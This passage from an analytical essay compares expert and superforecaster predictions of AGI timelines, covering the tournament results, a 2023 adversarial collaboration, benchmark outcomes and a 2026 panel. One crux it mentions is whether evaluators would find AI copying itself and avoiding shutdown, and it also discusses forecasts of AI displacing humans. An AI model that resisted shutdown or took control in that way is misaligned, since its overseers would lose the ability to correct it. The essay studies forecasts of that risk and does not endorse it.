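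Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest risks to humanity. About 42% of the experts had been to one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working on causes related to existential risk.

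Recruitment like this can create a gap even if the experts know no more than other people. Imagine 1,000 equally well-informed computer scientists. Three hundred of them give AGI by 2050 a 60% chance, and the other 700 give it 15%. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second apply to a tournament about existential risk, 120 applicants say 60% and 70 say 15%. The applicants' median is 60%, while the median for all 1,000 is 15%.

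The experts may have been more confident because of what they learned from studying the subject. The pattern of recruitment is compatible with both explanations, but it makes it harder to treat the experts' median as the opinion of specialists in general.

The superforecasters were also a selected group, having earned the title by answering questions that resolved quickly. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one comparison of superforecasters with other people in which the average question was open for 214 days. Forecasting AGI by 2100 involves a technical subject, a distant date and an event unlike anything in the past. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than specialists, but notes that there is little evidence that their skill extends to any of these.

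The expert sample was also very small, with 12 to 15 people answering for each date. The gap probably isn't due to chance, though, because 23 or 24 experts answered the question about "advanced AI", and their median date was 14 years earlier than the superforecasters'.

### The 2023 collaboration

The groups still disagreed after four months of discussion, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project was about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, so it is only indirect evidence about AGI dates.

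Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had stood out for their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety specialists and general researchers who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Because the groups were chosen to disagree, the project could help to explain the gap between them but could not measure how far opinion differs elsewhere.

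For eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote to one another on a forum and had a video call every two weeks with somebody from the other side, whose views they had to summarise. They also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers ought to change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

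Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against one of them, that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other or didn't understand each other's arguments. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists mostly matched.

The sceptics' main arguments did not completely match those the concerned group attributed to them. Some sceptics argued that 2100 was too soon to expect AI capable of causing extinction, because AGI was much harder than experts thought and because developing and deploying technology takes repeated attempts. Rosenberg and colleagues list this argument only among the sceptics' own. A few concerned participants did mention similar doubts, about extending trends or about very fast economic growth.

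The next explanation, that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030, accounted for little of the disagreement. Participants' forecasts implied that resolving one of the best cruxes, whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities such as AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would close only about 5% of the gap. People often argue about progress in AI capabilities, but for many capabilities it was a weak crux. One possible reason is that 2030 is early in a period that runs to 2100.

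Expectations for the longer term explained much more. The groups differed over how long it would take AI to far exceed human abilities in every relevant field. When Rosenberg and colleagues extended the period to 1,000 years and included a wider set of bad outcomes, the groups' total probabilities were fairly close. The concerned participants put most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the millennium. As with AGI in the tournament, a later cut-off date removed much of the disagreement.

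Finally, the groups differed in their broader views of the world. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the effect that humans, as a more intelligent species, had on other large mammals. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future and wanted real demonstrations. These differences would lead people to different AGI dates even if they had read the same papers, because in 2022 the case for AGI by 2050 still depended heavily on extending a trend.

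People's social circles may also matter. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence, but they can't rule out simple deference to friends and colleagues.

### Powerful AI and AI in control

Both groups nevertheless expected "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. Yet the sceptics' median year for AI displacing humans was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

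To answer Rosenberg and colleagues' displacement question with a year, participants had to expect AI to become at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. That is a very different test from AGI, which is about what a system can do. A company could own software that outperforms every accountant and lawyer, and people could still decide what it works on, switch it off and own everything it earns. Displacement requires AI to gain power that people now hold, and probably physical capabilities too. Some sceptics thought that even very capable AI would leave a long tail of tasks that only humans could do.

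A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two events can be in one person's mind. Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100 and displacement a 50% chance by 2450. The chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100 and still hasn't displaced humans by 2450 is then at least

90% + 50% − 100% = 40%

She thinks there is at least a two in five chance that people will remain in charge for 350 years after such AI exists. A concerned forecaster with a median of 2045 expects AI to take charge within decades, if it does at all.

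The sceptics expect a long wait between powerful AI and displacement, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists the reason as an open question. The ambiguity of "displacement" may be part of it. One reader asked whether the word would include people deferring to AI advisers that truly represent their interests, or gradually merging with AI. Someone who counts those cases would give an earlier year than someone who pictures only a takeover.

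The 90% and 88% forecasts are more useful for AGI because they show that people can disagree intensely about AI and still agree that human-level cognitive performance is likely this century. But they are forecasts for 2100, so they don't show whether the forecasters also agreed about 2050, the date that had divided the tournament's participants.

### The first results

By mid-2025 some of the tournament's AI questions had resolved, so the arguments about speed could be checked against events. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes on four tests. The ratios in the last column are new calculations.

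| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition-style mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Progress was faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, in 2022 the superforecasters expected AI to win its first olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025.

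The ratios measure how strongly the results favour the experts. After the MATH result alone, a reader who began with no opinion about which group understood AI progress better should think it 2.3 times as likely to be the experts as the superforecasters. The four results aren't independent, because the same unexpected improvement in language models led to all of them, so multiplying their ratios to get about 65 to 1 would overstate the evidence. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the ratio is somewhere between 2 and 4, which still supports the experts' view of the speed of progress.

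*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an earlier experiment in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, and the actual results on tests such as MATH fell far out in the tail of both groups' forecasts.

The teams that warned against over-optimistic experts were therefore wrong about these benchmarks, though they would have been right about climate technology. Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress there, and the experts' forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters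 had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

In both fields, the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 resolved questions, the groups were almost equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference between them. A general rule such as "trust the experts" or "discount the experts" would have done no better than chance at picking the more accurate group.

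Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two very simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This result covers all subjects together, and many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suit simple methods. It therefore gives little support to the participants who extended AI trends in 2022.

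### What the results imply for 2030 and 2100

The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and the AI experts gave 9%. The benchmark results are a good reason to think 1% was too low, because they show that the superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress in the first three years of the forecast period. The experts' 9% may have been too low as well, since they also underestimated it.

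Better scores on mathematics and reading are still some distance from AGI, and even further from Bostrom agreeing that it exists. People disagree about how large these gaps are. Someone who believes current methods lack an essential ingredient can accept every benchmark result and still keep a low forecast for 2030.

The 2030 resolution will help less than it may seem, because its two possible outcomes are very unequal as evidence. If Bostrom affirms AGI by then, the AI experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it 99% and the experts 91%, a ratio of only 1.09. A reader who starts out undecided between the two forecasts should then consider the superforecasters' forecast the better one with a probability of

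0.99 / (0.99 + 0.91) = 52%

If AGI has not arrived by 2030, we would therefore learn almost nothing about whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts.

There is even less evidence for 2100. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their long-run forecasts of existential risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. Its summary doesn't include the same comparison for AGI dates. More accurate forecasters may have given earlier dates, but the published results don't show this.

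The benchmarks can still affect a forecast for 2100 by changing the forecast for 2050. If a superforecaster concludes that progress is faster than she thought and raises her probability for 2050 from 20.5% to the experts' 45.5%, her probability for 2100 rises to about 83%, using the earlier calculation. The other 17% depends on what happens after 2050 if AGI has not arrived by then. In that case, today's progress will have run into some obstacle, such as a missing breakthrough, a war or a ban. High benchmark scores in 2025 are poor evidence about how long such an obstacle would last.

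Nobody has a track record of forecasts 78 years ahead. Rosenberg and colleagues mention research in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some questions 25 years ahead, though they were much less accurate than they were two years ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting* says that extending track records to long-range questions is an open problem. It recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These would show which group forecasts AI better over short periods, which is the only part of the dispute that people can settle soon.

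### Why the groups nearly agreed in 2026

On the institute's 2026 panel, the gap between experts and superforecasters had almost disappeared. Both groups gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Combining these figures gives the experts a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the superforecasters about 44% if their curve has the same shape as the experts'. In 2022, the chances by 2050 had been 45.5% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters.

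The obvious explanation is that four years of rapid progress changed the superforecasters' minds. The results had surprised them more than the experts, so they had more reason to revise their forecasts. This would also fit the worldviews Rosenberg and colleagues describe, since people who distrust theory and wait for demonstrations should update once they see them.

The experts' figures don't fit so well. If rapid progress was the only thing that mattered, their probability for 2050 should have risen too, but it fell by about five points. Several other things changed between the tournament and the panel:

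| What changed | Likely effect on superforecasters' figure for 2050 | Likely effect on experts' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI progress than expected | up, by more | up |
| A test covering every mainly non-physical occupation | down | down |
| Asking for years instead of probabilities | up | up |
| A broader group of experts | none | probably down |
| Observed change | from 20.5% to about 44% | from 45.5% to 40% |

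The simplest explanation for the drop in the experts' figure is that the panel asked different experts. The tournament's figure came from 12 to 15 people, many of whom worked on existential risk. The panel had far more experts, including economists and policy researchers. If all the invented computer scientists above had answered, instead of only those who applied, their median would have dropped from 60% to 15% without anyone changing their mind. The panel's superforecasters may also be different people from the 30 or so who answered the Bostrom question.

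The panel's stricter test, which AI fails if it falls short in a single occupation, probably lowered both groups' forecasts. The superforecasters' figure still rose, so their views may have changed by more than the increase in their figure.

The answer format has an effect in the opposite direction. When AI Impacts asked researchers for years rather than probabilities, the median chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years was 50%, compared with 30%. An effect of that size could account for most of the superforecasters' rise of about 23 points. The panel asks for a probability first and years afterwards, and nobody has measured whether this mixed format has the same effect.

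Wording alone can also change the superforecasters' forecasts a lot. In a survey just after the tournament that used a different definition, their median was 13% by 2070, whereas their tournament answers had implied about 43%. That 30-point gap, within a few months, is larger than the change from 2022 to 2026. Their forecasts for 2100 show no clear trend either. They were 74.8% for Bostrom's affirmation in 2022, 90% for powerful AI among the mostly superforecaster sceptics in 2023, and 80% for the panel's vote in 2026.

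Metaculus's general AI question is a rough control because its wording and format stayed the same. In October 2022 the community's median was 2040, about 18 years away. In June 2026, shortly after the panel's survey, it was February 2033, less than seven years away, so the expected wait had shrunk by more than half. The superforecasters' expected wait, measured to the year their probability reaches 50%, fell by a similar proportion, from about 55 years in 2022 to 28 in 2026. The experts' wait stayed at a little over 30 years.

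So new evidence probably explains much of the superforecasters' move, though the Metaculus crowd's membership also changed over those years. For the experts, the most likely explanation is that different people answered a harder question, which offset whatever experts had learned from four years of progress. The institute could test both explanations by asking the tournament's participants the Bostrom question again, with its original wording and dates, and comparing each person's answers with their answers from 2022.
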